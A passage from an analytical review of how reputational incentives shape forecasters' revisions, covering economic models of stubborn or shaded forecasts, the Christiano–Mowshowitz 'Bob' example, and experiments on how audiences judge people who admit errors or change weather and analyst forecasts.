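The outcome can be even worse if mediocre consultants improve faster than skilled ones. Suppose a skilled consultant's first signal is right 95% of the time and the second 96%. When the two conflict, the second has only a 56% chance of being right, so the consultant has little reason to switch. A mediocre consultant whose second signal is right 70% of the time has a much better reason to switch, but doing so would reveal that the consultant is mediocre. Both kinds may then repeat their first report regardless of what they have learned.

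Li also found cases in which forecasters stick to their first report even though the audience thinks better of those who change. This can happen when a wrong decision would be ruinous, so that clients pay far more for the very best advice than for good advice. Mediocre consultants then gamble on repeating their first report, because being right twice would earn them top pay. So many of them do this that those who revise are mostly skilled. In the example with the 90% signal, revising improves a forecaster's reputation once more than one in eight of the unskilled forecasters with conflicting signals refuse to revise. Li suggests that this could apply to wars, political reforms and financial crises, and expects audiences to value consistency more in routine work such as short-term forecasts of consumer demand.

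All of this requires experts to know how good they are. When not even the expert knows, Li finds that consistency always looks better. That case is probably more realistic for most pundits, who have no scored record to show them their own ability.

Letting experts state probabilities doesn't remove the problem in Li's model. A mediocre consultant whose first signal justifies only 50% won't report that figure, because it would reveal that they are mediocre. They will instead announce whatever a skilled consultant would have.

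The owner could instead ask for one report at the end, when the consultant has no earlier answer to defend. The owner then gets an honest account of the second signal but loses the first. Asking for both answers at the end is no better, since the consultant can give the later answer twice. Li finds that two reports at different times are still worth having when the decision needs great precision and skilled consultants aren't too rare. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, builds on this model to ask what forecasters should learn about their colleagues' forecasts before revising, since a colleague's agreement can make a forecaster more tempted to stand firm.

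### Bold beginners and stubborn veterans

Forecasters who publish a quantity, such as a cost or a date, can also choose how far to revise it. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) studied a manager who adjusts the investment in a project as news arrives, while onlookers judge the manager's ability from the adjustments. They found that the manager responds too strongly to news at first and too little later.

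An invented example shows why both could happen. Everyone expects a bridge to cost £100 million, with a standard deviation of £10 million. Each month, a forecaster makes a fresh estimate, with a typical error of £10 million if they are skilled and £20 million if they aren't, and combines it correctly with what they already know. A skilled forecaster's first estimate is as reliable as the general expectation, so they move halfway towards it. An unskilled forecaster should move only a fifth of the way. If both are honest, their revisions will typically have these sizes:

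| Typical revision (£ million) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 7.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Unskilled | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Skilled forecasters change their forecasts more at first because they have learned more, and less from the third month on because they have less left to learn. An onlooker should therefore take a large early change as a sign of skill and a large late change as a sign of a lack of skill. Forecasters who want to look skilled will exaggerate their early changes and understate their later ones.

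The opening move is also safe because, as Li points out, the manager has no reputation staked on the starting consensus, so leaving it does not admit a mistake, as every later move does. In *Learning from Experts*, a survey of this literature, Valsecchi (2018) similarly explains that managers become conservative later because responding to fresh news leads onlookers to conclude that their earlier decisions were wrong. Prendergast and Stole's manager also receives news of the same quality throughout, whereas Li's consultants get better news as they go along, so they can sometimes gain by admitting an error.

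If public forecasters behave like this manager, the two distortions will reinforce each other. An exaggerated first forecast needs a larger correction, which the forecaster is by then less willing to make. But finding that pattern in someone's record wouldn't prove that concern for reputation caused it, because volunteers in the Good Judgment Project also seem to have started out overconfident and corrected too little, even though their tournament scored them for accuracy.

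### Shading towards what everyone believes

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains why a forecaster who wants to seem well informed has a reason to move even a first forecast away from their honest estimate. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and the forecaster's own research points to 4%. If the research and the general expectation are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

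Clients who expect honesty can work backwards from 3% and conclude that the research pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and so expects the research to look a point too high. If the forecaster announces 2.5% instead, the clients will conclude that the research pointed to 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. The lower forecast is less accurate but makes the research look better.

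Clients who know about this trick will correct for the shading, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade further, so no fixed correction can keep working. Marinovic and colleagues report that clients can then trust only the direction of the forecaster's evidence, not its strength. They can believe a forecast of "above 2%", for example, but not one of "3%". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, conclude that forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus but are less precise than honest ones would be.

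Contests that reward only the most accurate forecaster create the opposite incentive, because anyone who forecasts near the consensus will at best share the prize with many others. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that contestants do best by giving their own evidence more weight than it deserves. Marinovic and colleagues find that forecasters who want both to look well informed and to win contests will report honestly only if the two incentives happen to cancel out.

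These models describe single forecasts. They apply to revisions to the extent that the audience has adopted the forecaster's last published figure as its own expectation, because the forecaster then has the same reason to stay close to that figure.

### Do forecasters behave this way?

The best-known test of this theory on professionals found evidence against it. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) reasoned that forecasters who want to look able will compromise between accuracy and copying the habits of able forecasters. If able forecasters make small revisions, the others should revise too little. But in forecasts of interest rates on US Treasury bills, according to Li's summary, forecasters revised too much, and those who made large revisions also made larger errors. Their biases were typical of inaccurate forecasters, whom nobody would imitate on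 purpose. Ehrbeck and Waldmann took this as more consistent with ordinary errors of judgement than with deliberate imitation.

Li replies that large changes can go with large errors even if everyone is honest. When skilled forecasters are rare, most changes of mind come from unskilled ones, and many of those changes will be wrong. This explains why people who revised a lot were less accurate, but it doesn't obviously explain why their revisions were too large. More recent work by Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, also favoured a psychological account. They broke down individual economic forecasters' revisions to see how the forecasters had used public information, and attributed the biases to overconfidence in their private information.

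Ehrbeck and Waldmann's result counts against only the models they tested, and it comes from one market. Forecasts of bill rates can also be checked fairly quickly, so a forecaster who stands by a bad number will soon look foolish, while someone forecasting a distant event can stand by one for years.

Researchers who study professionals can't see what a forecaster privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem with a laboratory game for 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. A computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core from one of two urns. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the other the shell gave no information about the core. One player, the reporter, saw the shell and announced a colour. A second player, the evaluator, then saw the announcement and the core, and estimated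 the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and so was paid for seeming well informed, as pundits often are.

Everyone knew beforehand what share of the cores were blue. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to say so, but one who saw an orange shell could claim it was blue. The researchers asked reporters to choose their plan before seeing the ball.

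Whether lying helped the reporter depended on how common blue cores were. With 60% blue cores, an orange shell meant a two-thirds chance of an orange core. An evaluator who trusted the reporter would give an estimate of 67% if the announcement matched the core and zero if it didn't. After seeing an orange shell, the reporter would therefore get an average estimate of 44% by telling the truth and 22% by announcing blue. With 80% blue cores, the core was more likely to be blue (57%) even after an orange shell, so the reporter would average 29% by telling the truth and 38% by lying.

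In the later rounds, when the players had some experience, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time with 60% blue cores and 37% of the time with 80%. They were more willing to hide their evidence when it contradicted a strong expectation, as the theory predicts. But they still hid it about half the time with 60% blue cores, when honesty could have been rewarded. About 41% of reporters mostly planned to lie in both conditions, and 30% mostly planned to tell the truth in both, even though lying paid better with 80% blue cores.

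Reporters' uncertainty about the evaluators accounted for some of the dishonesty. When a computer program that treated every announcement as true replaced the human evaluators, the share of honest plans with 60% blue cores rose to about two thirds. With 80% blue cores, the share hardly changed, because reporters still gained by lying to such an evaluator. A program that started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience produced no more honesty than human evaluators did.

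The human evaluators also misjudged the reporters. With 80% blue cores, when a reporter said blue and the core turned out to be orange, evaluators put the chance that the urn was informative at 30% on average. Someone who knew how often reporters lied would have said 44%, because many of those reporters had in fact seen an orange shell. Meloso and colleagues found that the evaluators behaved like people who took a correct announcement as a sign of honesty and a wrong one as a sign of lying. This mistake made lying less profitable, but not by enough to make reporters honest.

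Reporters in the game announced one colour when everybody knew the odds, and they had no earlier statement to revise. So the experiment supports one part of the argument, that people paid to look well informed will hide evidence their audience would find surprising. It can't show how much stronger the temptation becomes when the evidence also contradicts something they said earlier.

### Bob and the recession

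In *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to everyday argument. He imagined a forecaster, Bob, who in January gives a 75% chance of a recession that summer. By February Bob believes the chance is 50%, but he reports 70%.

Bob's listeners won't know for months whether there is a recession, but they can compare his February number with his January one straight away. A fall of 25 points suggests that he was badly wrong in January, whereas a fall of five looks like fine-tuning. If he keeps taking off five points a month, he will reach 50% in June without making a dramatic change. The sum of his squared changes will be 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125, against 0.0625 for a single honest step, so by that measure he seems five times as steady.

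While Bob says 70% but believes 50%, his expected Brier score is 0.2² = 0.04 worse than if he reported his belief. His published forecasts also break the martingale property, because he knows in February that he will announce a lower figure in March. His audience sees him updating slowly, although his private belief changed at once.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the name for that reason. He argued that Bob has updated perfectly well and is lying about it, so people should call it dishonest update reporting. He also pointed out that Bob's strategy is best only for someone who doesn't mind lying or misleading others. Besides shading his numbers, such a person would avoid clear statements wherever he could and try to make sure that nobody could reconstruct what he had said before. Alice, who reports what she believes, will look less capable than Bob and perhaps unaware of the unwritten rules.

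Mowshowitz thought that Christiano's remedies, such as social disapproval of slow updating, would mostly lead Bob to hide his slow updating better. He preferred the policy of a financial firm where he had once worked, which was to fire anyone it caught lying about anything, including a probability.

But Christiano had written that he expected "unconscious bias rather than conscious misrepresentation". Readers of the exchange defended him on this point, arguing that the story of Bob describes what forecasters gain by revising slowly, and that people can respond to a reward without thinking about it. Someone who has often been embarrassed by large changes of mind may find the case for 50% oddly unconvincing, settle on 70%, and report that figure in good faith. One reader went further and thought it reasonable to revise slowly when the only new evidence is an argument, and to wait for other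 kinds of evidence.

Mowshowitz is right about the Bob in the story, who believes one number and says another to protect himself. But the story doesn't show how many real forecasters are like Bob, and neither side offered data. Many cases probably fall between the two sides' accounts. A forecaster may suspect that the latest figures will be awkward, put off reading them, and so never form a second number to conceal.

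A private bet could sometimes show whether a forecaster is lying or sincere. Suppose Bob were offered, in confidence, a $60 ticket that pays $100 if there is a recession. He should want to buy it if he really believes the probability is 70%, and refuse it if he believes 50%. The distinction matters because the threat of dismissal may deter a liar but does little for a sincere forecaster, who first has to notice that concern for his reputation is influencing his judgment.

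### What a listener can infer

Suppose Bob's estimate falls from 75% to 50%, but he protects his reputation by announcing 70%. Listeners can't tell from that number alone whether he believes 70% or something lower. If they know that he always reports a fifth of his true change, they can multiply the five-point fall by five and recover the 50%. A long record would reveal the habit, because only about half of the events he had lowered from 75% to 70% would have happened. But few people leave such a record, and the fraction Bob reports may vary with how much of his reputation depends on the earlier forecast.

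Without a record, the listener can only infer a range. If Bob reports between a fifth and all of his change, his true belief lies between 50% and 70%. If Bob learns that people multiply his changes by five, he can say 74% when he wants them to infer 70%. As with the growth forecasts, the listener can rely on the direction of the change but not its size.

An unchanged forecast is even harder to interpret. If Bob repeats 75% after a month of important news, the news may have cancelled out, or he may have changed his mind and not want to admit it. A listener who knows that Bob dislikes revising should treat his unchanged forecast as weaker support for 75% than the same forecast from Alice.

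Large revisions can mislead too. Forecasters can more easily justify a sudden change by pointing to one striking piece of news than explain a gradual loss of confidence. So Bob may keep his public forecast at 70% until a strong employment report comes out, then drop it to 50% and credit the report. Listeners will think the report lowered his estimate by twenty points, when he had believed 50% since February and only used the report as an excuse to revise.

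Shading also hurts forecasters who don't do it. Suppose Alice moves from 75% to 70% because she believes 70%. A listener who has learned to multiply revisions by five will think she believes 50%. If the listener can't tell whether a forecaster reports fully, like Alice, or shades, like Bob, and thinks the two equally likely, the best guess on hearing 70% is a true belief of 60%, which is ten points too low for Alice and ten points too high for Bob.

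## How observers judge people who admit they were wrong

In the reputational models, readers think less of a forecaster who revises, but most experiments have found that observers think better of people who admit a mistake than of people who don't. These results are compatible because they compare the person who changes course with different people.

Suppose a bridge engineer forecasts a June opening, and a reporter then finds that the spreadsheet behind the forecast counted public holidays as working days. The engineer can make a wrongness admission, a public statement that an earlier claim was mistaken. Researchers could compare the engineer's reputation afterwards with that of an engineer who insists on June, one who says nothing, or one who got the date right from the start. Observers could easily rate the engineer who admits the mistake above the one who insists on June but below the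 one who was right from the start. Correcting a wrong first report produced the same pattern in the earlier example of 200 forecasters, once readers knew the outcome.

### Admitting a mistake or refusing to

In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) first studied a pitch competition in the United States, where 84 startup founders presented their plans to venture capitalists. The venture capitalists asked each founder two or three questions and sometimes contradicted the founder's claims. Coders who didn't know the study's purpose read the transcripts and judged that 20 founders had backed down. These founders' odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times those of the other 64.

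The paper describes founders who backed down as 5.87 times "more likely" to advance. This overstates the difference, because 5.87 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Only 22 founders advanced, and the reported odds ratio fits just one way of dividing them: 11 of the 20 who backed down (55%) and 11 of the 64 who didn't (17%). Founders who backed down were therefore about three times as likely to advance. With so few finalists, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 18.

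The investors, who would decide whether the founders advanced, may also have been rewarding them for taking advice rather than for being honest about a mistake. One investor told a founder who sold insoles that the design was really for whole shoes, and the founder agreed that "the insole model might not be the way to go". Another suggested selling through the company's own website as well as Amazon, and the founder said he would. Some of the other 64 may have admitted no mistake because they never faced a good objection.

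The experiments make a cleaner comparison. In one, 311 online volunteers read about an entrepreneur whose profit forecast was 5% too high because it left out labour costs. Half read that he corrected the forecast, and half read that he insisted it was right. Other volunteers rated a person giving an opinion about a land dispute, or a candidate for a job as a judge or politician. In each cell below, the first number is the average rating out of 7 for someone who backed down, and the second is for someone who refused.

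| Person judged | Intelligence | Confidence | Should advance, or suits the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur with a faulty forecast | 5.13 / 3.97 | 4.50 / 5.65 | 4.95 / 3.45 |
| Person discussing a land dispute | 5.10 / 3.74 | 4.61 / 5.54 | – |
| Candidate for judge | 4.46 / 3.36 | 4.07 / 5.51 | 4.38 / 2.87 |
| Candidate for politician | 4.66 / 3.07 | 4.33 / 5.41 | 4.18 / 3.33 |

Observers judged people who refused to back down as more confident and less intelligent every time. For the entrepreneur, each of the three gaps was about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

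The entrepreneur's perceived intelligence seems to have affected the final verdict more than his perceived confidence did. Backing down raised his rating for advancing by 1.50 points. In the statistical analysis, seeming more intelligent accounted for a gain of 0.87 and seeming less confident for a loss of 0.20. Neither accounted for the remaining gain of 0.83. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary the two impressions separately, and a volunteer who liked the entrepreneur might have rated him higher on everything.

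The loss of perceived confidence is also only partly a penalty, because the perception is probably accurate. The volunteers rated how certain the entrepreneur was of his knowledge, and someone who has just found a mistake in his own figures probably is less certain. A forecaster who moves from 75% to 50% is likewise telling readers that they are less certain. The loss becomes a penalty when the audience is looking for confidence. John and colleagues asked 186 people to choose between a candidate who had changed his position in a debate after hearing contrary facts and one who had not. For a job as an engineer, 73% chose the candidate who had changed his position, compared with 49% for a job as a motivational speaker.

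John and colleagues suggest that this difference helps explain why people call politicians flip-floppers but applaud judges for changing their minds. Their figures support only a weaker claim. Backing down helped the politician less than it helped the judge, but volunteers still thought the politician who backed down was more suitable than the one who refused.

Francesca Gino was one of the paper's four authors. According to Many Co-Authors, a website set up by some of her collaborators, Harvard University placed her on leave in June 2023 after an investigation and asked for the retraction of four other articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard. The website collects co-authors' statements about where the data for her papers came from and whether they are available, but it says nobody has vetted the answers. The statements can show who says they handled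 the data, but not whether the data are sound. John and colleagues posted their data online, so others can repeat the analysis, but doing so wouldn't reveal changes made before posting.

Other researchers' results therefore matter more here than usual. In a conference poster, *Changing Minds, Gaining Trust*, Lande-Brenner and Mayo (2025) also report that people place more trust in those who change their view in response to contrary information than in those who keep it, especially when the information is objective. The work on scientists below is consistent with this.

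### What prompted the change

In an older study, *Attributional Bias and the Easily Persuaded Other* (Cialdini, Braver and Lewis, 1974), observers watched one person try to change another's mind about a matter of taste. According to John and colleagues, the observers thought people who resisted were more intelligent than people who were persuaded. The observers may have seen the exchange as a contest of wits that the persuaded person lost.

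John and colleagues tried to reproduce both results in one experiment. They told 645 people about someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime and had then been contradicted. In the factual version, the person was asked for a view based on the evidence, then contradicted by a study comparing murder rates across American states. In the opinion version, the person was asked for a personal opinion, then contradicted by another participant's answer in a poll.

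In the factual version, volunteers rated people who backed down at 4.72 out of 7 for good judgment, against 3.81 for those who held firm, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In the opinion version, those who held firm scored higher, at 4.60 against 3.74, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Ratings of intelligence followed the same pattern, though the benefit of backing down in the factual version was small (4.29 against 3.93). Backing down made people look much less confident whichever version the volunteers read (3.17 against 5.65, a difference of 1.93 standard deviations).

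Whether capital punishment deters crime is a factual question in both versions, so the usual summary, that people should change their minds about facts and stand firm on opinions, does not fit well. The versions also differed in how good a reason the person had to change, and the observers may have been responding to that. A study of several states is some evidence about deterrence, but one stranger's answer in a poll is almost none, and reversing a view because of it shows poor judgment.

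Observers may judge forecasters more harshly for an unexplained revision than for a large one. A reader who sees only that a date has moved by two years can't tell whether the forecaster found new data or gave in to criticism. Revisions to AI timelines are especially likely to raise this suspicion, because forecasters often make them in response to arguments, and readers who reject an argument will see giving in to it as weakness.

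### Whether people foresee the reaction, and whether privacy helps

People might refuse to back down because they don't realise how refusing looks to others. John and colleagues tested this with a real dispute from the 1980s, in which indigenous Chileans refused an electricity company's growing offers for their land. The researchers asked 198 volunteers whether money or culture mattered more to the residents, then showed them a quotation from a resident that supported the opposite answer. Half the volunteers imagined changing their minds, half imagined keeping their view, and all predicted how an observer would rate them.

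The volunteers correctly predicted that backing down would make them look less confident (predicted ratings of 3.75 against 4.85) and more intelligent (4.63 against 3.98). But they expected a gain in perceived intelligence of only 0.65 points, while the ratings from separate observers who judged people in the same dispute showed a gain of 1.36. People seem to expect only about half the gain in perceived intelligence they would get, and to slightly overestimate the loss of perceived confidence.

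In the last study, 816 people made a real choice about whether to back down in the same dispute. John and colleagues told some that one other participant would see and rate their decision, and others that twenty would. They also promised a small bonus that depended on looking either confident or sensible. Of those who expected one rater, 56.3% backed down, compared with 50.6% of those who expected twenty. It made no overall difference which rating the bonus depended on, and the researchers concluded that people care more about saving face than about making the impression they are paid to make.

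That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Even in the "private" condition, a stranger judged the decision, and the bonus was at most 20 cents. The paper reports a statistically significant effect of privacy, but its coefficients imply that the whole effect came from one of the two bonus groups, where about 62% backed down in front of one person and 51% in front of twenty. In the other group, privacy made almost no difference. Across both groups the gap was 5.7 points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten. One resident's words are also weak evidence about a whole community, so some people who kept their view may have been unconvinced. It is plausible that people back down more easily in private, and practices that let forecasters revise privately before publishing rely on this idea, but the experiment supports it only weakly.

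### Admitting a mistake or saying nothing

When a forecast looks bad, the forecaster can say nothing. This is easier than defending the forecast, and it is a more realistic alternative to admitting a mistake than openly refusing to admit one.

Psychologists directly tested the effect of silence in five experiments with 2,420 American participants, who read an invented news report about a scientist whose finding another laboratory had failed to reproduce. In one version, the scientist said "it looks like I was wrong about the effect". In another, the scientist still thought the effect was real, and in a third, the scientist declined to comment. In the first two experiments, people rated the scientist who admitted the mistake as the most trustworthy, including for expertise. The version they read explained at least 8% of the variation in the ratings.

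Because "no comment" can sound evasive, the silent scientist in the fifth experiment was instead described as not having been contacted. People still trusted the scientist who admitted being wrong more than the silent one, and trusted the one who refused to admit it least. The practical benefits were less consistent. In two of the three experiments that measured it, support for funding the scientist's own research was higher after an admission than after silence. Admission didn't directly raise trust in science as a whole, and in the fifth experiment people who read the admission were slightly less willing to fund science than those who read about the silent scientist.

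Silence did no harm in *No harm in being self-corrective*, a pair of German studies by Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021). In the second study, 288 people read an interview with a researcher about his earlier work. He either expressed doubts about the findings, called them definite, or said nothing either way. Ratings were out of 6:

| | Denied any doubt | Said nothing | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
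| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future findings | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

What the researcher said accounted for 15% of the variation in ratings of integrity and goodwill, 10% for expertise and 9% for credibility. Almost all of this came from lower ratings for the researcher who denied having doubts. The researcher who expressed doubts was not rated statistically significantly higher than the one who said nothing, though the study was too small to rule out a modest gain in perceived integrity.

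This doesn't contradict the failed-replication experiments, because nobody had challenged the finding in the German interview. Readers of the silent version had no reason to think anything was wrong, whereas the scientist who answered "no comment" was ignoring a problem that readers already knew about. Together, the results suggest that an admission gains trust mainly when the audience has already heard about the mistake. A forecaster who points out an unnoticed error may get no visible credit for it, although readers still benefit from the correction.

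Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, found a similar imbalance in five studies with 2,034 people. They studied intellectual humility, an awareness that one's knowledge may be limited or wrong, so the scientists being judged didn't have to admit a particular error. In the first study, people who saw scientists as more intellectually humble also tended to trust them more (a correlation of 0.62), but this doesn't show that perceived humility caused the trust.

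In the next three studies, people read articles about an invented scientist. A colleague described her in one version as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" and in another as "not afraid to assert what she knows". People rated the humble scientist 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations higher for trustworthiness, but believed her research only slightly more. When Koetke and colleagues offered information about a plant-rich diet that one of the scientists recommended, 36% of those who had read the humble version asked for it, compared with 21% of the others.

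Two of these studies also included a neutral description. Compared with it, the arrogant description clearly lowered trust in both studies, but the humble one clearly raised trust in only one. In the study of a scientist researching treatments for long COVID, average trust out of 7 was 5.62 for the arrogant version, 6.17 for the neutral one and 6.43 for the humble one. The difference between the neutral and humble versions could have been due to chance, and people believed her research about equally in both.

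The results were weaker when scientists expressed the humility themselves. In the fifth study, 679 people read an interview with a scientist who recommended taking a break from social media. The scientist talked about changing beliefs and sharing credit, described the limits of the methods, described the limits of the results, or did none of these. Overall trust didn't differ detectably between versions, perhaps because all four scored above 6 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. But belief in the research was lower when the scientist discussed the limits of the methods (5.02) or the results (4.89) than in the neutral version (5.39). It was almost unchanged, at 5.32, when the scientist talked about changing beliefs and sharing credit.

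Readers believed a finding a little less when the scientist described its limitations. Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, which it would be if the aim were to persuade people. But if the limitations were real, these readers had understood what the scientist told them. Forecasters should expect the same response when they explain what could make their forecast wrong, and shouldn't count it as a loss of reputation.

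### Admitting a mistake or never having made one

The reputational models predict that someone who corrects an error will look worse than someone who was right all along. None of these experiments tests that directly, because everyone judged in John and colleagues' experiments had taken a position that the evidence contradicted, and every scientist in the failed-replication experiments had a finding that failed to replicate. A direct test would need to include a scientist whose finding held up, or an entrepreneur whose first forecast included labour costs.

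The silent German researcher comes closest, since readers had no reason to doubt his work, and the researcher who expressed doubts did just as well. But those doubts were mild. He said there might be reasons why his old results no longer applied and that he would call them preliminary, without saying they were wrong.

Altenmüller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger who admitted an error in a post got lower ratings for expertise, but higher ones for integrity and goodwill, than a blogger who didn't. In their own first study, a researcher who admitted weaknesses in his old work got ratings for expertise no lower than those of a researcher who denied any. They think the kind of mistake explains the difference. The blogger had overgeneralised from some results, which may have looked like carelessness that could happen again. The researcher said that his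 "current methodological knowledge" had revealed the weaknesses, so his admission was also evidence that he had learned something.

In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Ebersole, Axt and Nosek surveyed American adults, students and researchers and found that scientists' reputations depended more on how they pursued knowledge and responded to replication attempts than on whether their original results were true. An error should therefore do limited damage to the reputation of someone who handles it well, though the findings don't rule out some damage.

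### From scientists to forecasters

The readers in these experiments usually knew that the person had been wrong, or at least that there was good evidence against them. When a forecaster revises a date ten years away, nobody knows yet whether the old or the new date is better, so a forecaster who stands firm can't look as foolish as an entrepreneur who denies that he has to pay his staff. Much of the advantage of backing down in the experiments came from how bad it looked to refuse, so that advantage should shrink when refusing still seems reasonable.

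The effect of a hostile audience is harder to judge, because the experiments contained so little hostility. The volunteers were reading about strangers, and none had a reputation or a policy at stake. In the death-penalty experiment, the results for good judgment held after John and colleagues allowed for the volunteers' own views on capital punishment, which is mildly reassuring. But Koetke and colleagues found that American conservatives rated the humility of scientists in general much lower than liberals did (3.15 against 3.74 out of 5). An audience that already thinks a group is arrogant may interpret its admissions of error less kindly, but none of these studies tested that.

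Real audiences also pay less attention. In their first study, Altenmüller and colleagues excluded 105 of 521 people who wrongly reported whether the researcher had criticised his own work or planned to reform his methods. That is sensible for measuring how people react to an admission they have understood. But a public audience includes people who misunderstand the admission, and others who read only the headline or a critic's summary. The vignettes also had no critic telling readers that the admission proved the whole project worthless, as Marcus did when Kokotajlo moved his date.

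Some of the findings probably apply to forecasters too. Observers saw people who changed their minds as less confident whether or not they approved of the change, so forecasters should expect this from friendly and hostile readers alike. The harm from denying all doubt appeared with German and American readers and with several kinds of scientist. It may be smaller for forecasters, but there is no obvious reason for it to disappear.

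Saying what one will do differently may also help. In the other half of their second study, Altenmüller and colleagues had participants read a researcher's response to proposed reforms in psychology, such as publishing data. Participants rated the credibility of his future findings at 4.31 out of 6 when he said he would adopt the reforms, 3.76 when he was undecided and 3.46 when he refused. Forecasters could similarly name the assumption that failed and explain how they will treat it in the next forecast.

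Nobody in these experiments changed their mind more than once. Forecasters may revise their forecasts every few months, and a reader who admires the first correction may lose patience by the fourth. Studies of changed official advice and updated projections are closer to that situation than vignettes about a single admission.

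## What happens to trust when a published forecast changes

When a source updates a forecast, readers see inconsistency: the source has changed its number. If the outcome or better evidence is already available, they also see how inaccurate the source was. Reversals of official advice usually involve both inconsistency and inaccuracy, so a fall in trust afterwards could come from either. Experiments with snow forecasts separate the two most clearly.

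### Snow forecasts that change and snow forecasts that miss

Weather forecasters sometimes delay an update because they fear they will lose trust if they change the forecast. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a case from October 2016, when forecasters warned of destructive winds in western Washington State on a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly fading, but they didn't immediately downgrade the warning. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

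Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments with 683 students. Each student advised schools on whether to close on a Wednesday, using snowfall forecasts from Monday and Tuesday, and then learned how much snow fell. The schools were supposed to close for six inches or more. The researchers separately varied whether the Tuesday forecast repeated Monday's and whether it matched the snowfall. Students rated their trust in each week's forecasts from 1 to 6.

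| Experiment | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Trust if it changed and was right | Trust if it stayed the same and was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Errors reduced trust more than changes did in every experiment. Changes reduced trust the most in the third experiment, the only one in which every change crossed the six-inch threshold, so readers may mind a revision more when it reverses what they should do. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that forecasters shouldn't sacrifice accuracy for consistency, because students trusted forecasts that changed and were right more than forecasts that stayed the same and were wrong. In the third experiment, though, chance could explain that difference.

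The third experiment also includes a source that was right from the start, a comparison missing from the studies of admitted mistakes. Trust averaged 3.70 when both forecasts were right, 3.21 when Tuesday's forecast corrected Monday's, 3.11 when both were wrong, and 2.89 when Tuesday's abandoned a correct forecast. Correcting an error earned less trust than never making one, as the reputational models predict. In those models, however, a forecaster who is wrong twice ranks lowest, while the students' trust was lowest when the forecaster had abandoned a correct forecast.

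These ratings weaken the case for updating, though accuracy is a better reason to update than trust. A forecaster who revises gets 3.21 if the new number is right and 2.89 if the old one was. One who stands firm gets 3.11 if the new number is right and 3.70 if the old one was. Someone who cared only about these ratings should revise only when at least 89% sure of the new number. That threshold is rough because it depends on the small gap between 3.21 and 3.11, but the incentive to stand firm is clear.

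The penalty for changing may not extend to real forecasts. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), 398 students did the same task with 130 pairs of forecasts, most taken unaltered from the records of a 2017 snowstorm. Each extra inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%, while each extra inch of change between Monday and Tuesday lowered those odds by about 8%. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that a change alerts people to uncertainty and makes them more careful. But large changes in real forecasts may come with other features, such as snowfalls so heavy that the decision is easy. The result is therefore better evidence that changes can be harmless than that they build trust.

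Half of these students also saw the probability of six or more inches. Their odds of giving a lower trust rating were about 20% smaller than the other students', and errors reduced their trust in the forecasts less.

### Analysts and central banks

Investors can see that an analyst's revisions are inconsistent before there is any outcome to check them against. Potsaid, Rupar and Venkataraman, in *How Do Retail Investors Evaluate the Credibility of Directionally Inconsistent Analyst Revisions?*, studied stock analysts who raise their forecast of a company's earnings while downgrading its shares, or the reverse. The conflict is between two revisions made at the same time, rather than between a new revision and an earlier one. When analysts revise both the forecast and the share rating together, about a third of the revisions conflict in this way. This can be reasonable, because a company may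 be about to earn more than expected when its share price has already risen too far.

In the experiment, people playing prospective investors judged an analyst who had just moved a share from "hold" to "buy" or "sell". They thought the analyst less competent when the earnings forecast moved in the opposite direction. No outcome had shown the analyst to be wrong, so inconsistency alone lowered their opinion. Perceived trustworthiness fell more for analysts with no financial ties to the company than for those with ties, especially when the new advice was to buy. Potsaid and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that investors find it hard to draw conclusions from the behaviour of an analyst who may have an ulterior motive.

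Ordinary investors often don't learn an analyst's reasons, and they may react more strongly than professionals. Potsaid and colleagues cite research that found no evidence that the market as a whole treats analysts' conflicting share revisions as less credible. Their example shows how easily outsiders can see a conflict that may not exist. They describe an analyst who downgraded LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, while raising an earnings estimate from $2.92 a share for 2020 to $4.61 for 2021. Because those figures are for different years, they don't by themselves show that the analyst revised an estimate.

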